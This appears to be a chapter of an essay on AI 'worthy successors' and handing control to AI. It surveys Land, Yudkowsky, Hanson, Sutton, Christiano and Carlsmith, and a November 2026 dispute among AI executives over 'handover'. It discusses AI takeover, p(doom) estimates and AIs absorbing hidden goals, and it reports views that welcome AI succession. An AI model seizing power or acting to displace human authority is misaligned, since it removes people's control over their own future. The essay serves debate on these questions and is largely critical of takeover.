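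If Land were right, the successors would go on becoming more intelligent for no further purpose, which some people may find sublime. He dismissed the complaint that this would be the end of us, saying that "sadness isn't an argument". He is right that a conclusion can be both dreadful and true, but that gives nobody a reason to help bring the outcome about.

### The missing ingredient

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued the opposite, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His best example is boredom. Successors who shared every human value except the wish for variety might work out the single best experience a mind can have and then repeat it forever. Successors who cared about everything except whether anyone was conscious would build a civilization with no one there to experience it, like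 Bostrom's Disneyland.

The claim depends on how values combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients and our AI successors care about nine. The future keeps about 90 per cent of its value if the ingredients add up, but none if they multiply. Yudkowsky says that losing any one of several values would destroy the future's value, but he doesn't say this of every value. Consciousness is a convincing example, since kindness and beauty seem to need somebody to experience them, but a sense of humour is a less convincing one.

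Robin Hanson objects that if a future is worthless whenever its inhabitants don't share our values in detail, then a future inhabited by our human descendants would be worthless too. In a 2023 Quillette article, "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", he pointed out that our descendants would come to have very different values from ours even if nobody built AI, just as our values would shock our distant ancestors. He regards AIs as another kind of descendant.

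Human descendants do inherit bodies and brains much like ours, with the same pains and much the same affections, which AIs may lack. Current language models inherit human values from human text instead, and Belrose and Pope base much of their optimism on that. But in his February talk, Sutton predicted that future AI will learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human data. If so, the successors he wants people to be proud of would inherit less from people than today's models do.

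Sutton also told Patel that an AI that absorbs knowledge from its copies could absorb hidden goals that "warp" it. He raised this as a problem for the AIs, but it is also a problem for the humans who create them, because successors that begin with excellent values might not keep them.

### Risk advocates who would accept an heir

Yudkowsky's argument is about values and would apply equally to a biological machine. Other risk advocates have said outright that they would hand the future to the right AI.

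In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano calls an AI a good successor if building it and handing it the universe would be reasonable. An AI can deserve moral concern without being a good successor. For example, people shouldn't torture a conscious chess program, but that doesn't mean they should hand it the universe.

Christiano noticed that many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He thinks these people picture the AIs as children, and that companies are just as fair a comparison. One could imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, rather than AIs spreading through it and making strange art. That future might be valuable, but he doesn't think anyone should assume so.

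He still wanted philosophers to work on the question urgently, since an unaligned AI that was a good successor would offer an alternative if alignment proved too hard. One of his ideas, a kind of golden rule, is to let a civilisation develop inside a simulation and see whether it would hand its world to beings like us if the positions were reversed. If it would, people might have reason to do the same for it. The test only works if the simulated civilisation does not suspect that it is being watched, and people would have to create and then judge a whole world of possibly conscious beings.

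Joe Carlsmith explores the ethics further in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He wants people to meet AI with curiosity and gentleness, as they might meet an intelligent animal, and he worries about treating a possibly conscious being as a mere tool or enemy. He also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska for thirteen summers. Treadwell's gentleness did not make the bears gentle, and one eventually killed and ate him.

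One of the essays, "An even deeper atheism", applies the fragility argument to people. If a small difference in values can ruin the future, then other people's values, after enough reflection and with enough power, might ruin it too. Someone who followed the argument to its conclusion would want to control the future personally. Carlsmith takes this as a warning. In "Being nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is the imaginary paperclip maximiser), he looks to the ways people with different values already live together, such as respecting one another's boundaries and sharing power. He thinks people may owe some of this to AIs too.

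So Christiano, Carlsmith and Faggella disagree with Sutton and Verdon about how likely it is that whatever AI the race produces will be a good successor, not about whether a successor could be made of silicon. This likelihood directly affects p(doom). Carlsmith reached his estimate of 5 per cent by multiplying six probabilities, one of which was a 95 per cent chance that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks an AI that seizes power is as likely to be a good successor as a bad one would use 50 per cent instead, which lowers the estimate to 2.7 per cent.

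Neither side has much evidence about that last factor. But if an AI seized power from people who didn't want to give it up, that would be a bad sign, because it would show how the AI treats others when it can win.

### Would it be right?

Patel pressed Sutton on why kinship should be comforting. Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would be comfortable with future generations becoming Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world, that the current situation is "pretty bad", and that a species shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because it was there first.

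Patel replied that people in tsarist Russia who were right to want change should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He offered the analogy of parents who don't plan their children's careers but raise them to be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach but agreed that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people".

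That condition would allow humanity to fade away as Moravec described if people freely chose to upload themselves or have fewer children, but it would not allow a takeover. It is also hard to see how eight billion people could all consent to anything. A majority could vote to hand over power, but the decision would also affect people who had not consented, and it could kill them.

There is hardly ever a reason to remove people, even for someone who judges outcomes by total wellbeing and so may think consent matters little beside astronomical numbers of happy AIs. Bostrom's larger estimate has 2 × 10^20 stars within reach, and leaving the Sun and its planets to humanity would leave the AI successors with only one fewer. They could have nearly everything without harming anyone, unless they thought humans might build a dangerous rival. People who believe in worthy successors can therefore ask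 for AIs that leave humans alone, and an AI unwilling to give up so little would hardly be a worthy successor.

### The handover argument

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies began to argue publicly about giving up control to AI. On 22 November, a few days after the Riemann proof was announced, Alexandr Wang of Meta published a warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence and should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him calling it "lazy" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

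The next day Wang added that the path was "not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He praised Meta for delaying its Muse model and said Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power for serving customers instead of self-improvement. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The omission matters because if nobody can control such a machine, the only way to avoid a handover is not to build it.

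On 25 November, Axios reported that rival executives were disputing a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. The evidence included an old internal slide that came out in litigation. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes the slide to Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan and quotes its vision of a better world, a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

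Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides better and faster than democracy. He doubts that claim, but says that even if it is true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

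He distinguished government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where his view is mixed. More automation could save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI building its own successors and on deployments that destroy jobs too quickly, and he wants caution when AI does alignment research. He also thinks people will want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

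That last charge is partly fair, since every leading company sells systems that do more and more work unaided. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei didn't address his own earlier remarks. In February he said people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". At the end of 2024 he predicted that AIs would be "the leaders" and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". The February remark fits his distinction because it concerns particular tasks. The 2024 remark is awkward for him, but it was a prediction, and he may not have been recommending that outcome.

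A bigger difficulty is that governing consists largely of tasks. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs*, a LessWrong post, imagines a president who makes every decision himself but bases each one on briefings and analyses written by an AI. The commenter calls this "epistemic handoff" and thinks it looks a lot like a disguised handoff of the decisions themselves. Voters could keep every democratic procedure Amodei wants to protect and still have nobody who understands the choices well enough to reject the AI's advice.

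*Obsolete* objects to an earlier step, the decision to build a machine that can replace human labour at all. It argues that a democratic process worthy of the name would start with that question, and that Amodei has already answered it for everyone. He calls joint oversight by democratic governments "the work of years", yet has written that powerful AI could exist next year. *Obsolete* grants that it might become wrong to let a human operate when a robot surgeon is much better, and that the same could happen in many other fields. But individuals who hand over particular decisions can change their minds, whereas a small group of technologists who hand over everything permanently would be deciding for everybody else.

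People could also hand power to AIs without accepting them as humanity's successors. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, which Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have all cited as an inspiration, AIs called Minds make the important decisions and humans live long, free and pleasant lives. Someone could want that future without caring whether the Minds feel anything, and someone else could think that AIs matter morally but should never govern.

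Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, told Axios that the expectation of a handover to AI is a "silent consensus" and extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them think it would be good. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected on different grounds, citing the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. If authority belongs to people because they are people, then how wise or happy the machines are doesn't matter. Few theorists in either camp would make this argument, though many voters might.

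Mowshowitz thinks critics are wrong to call Anthropic's plan "Handoverism", because he doesn't believe the company has a plan. He asks how anyone who builds a superintelligence will avoid handing power to it. If they can't avoid that without something even worse happening, he writes, perhaps nobody should build one.
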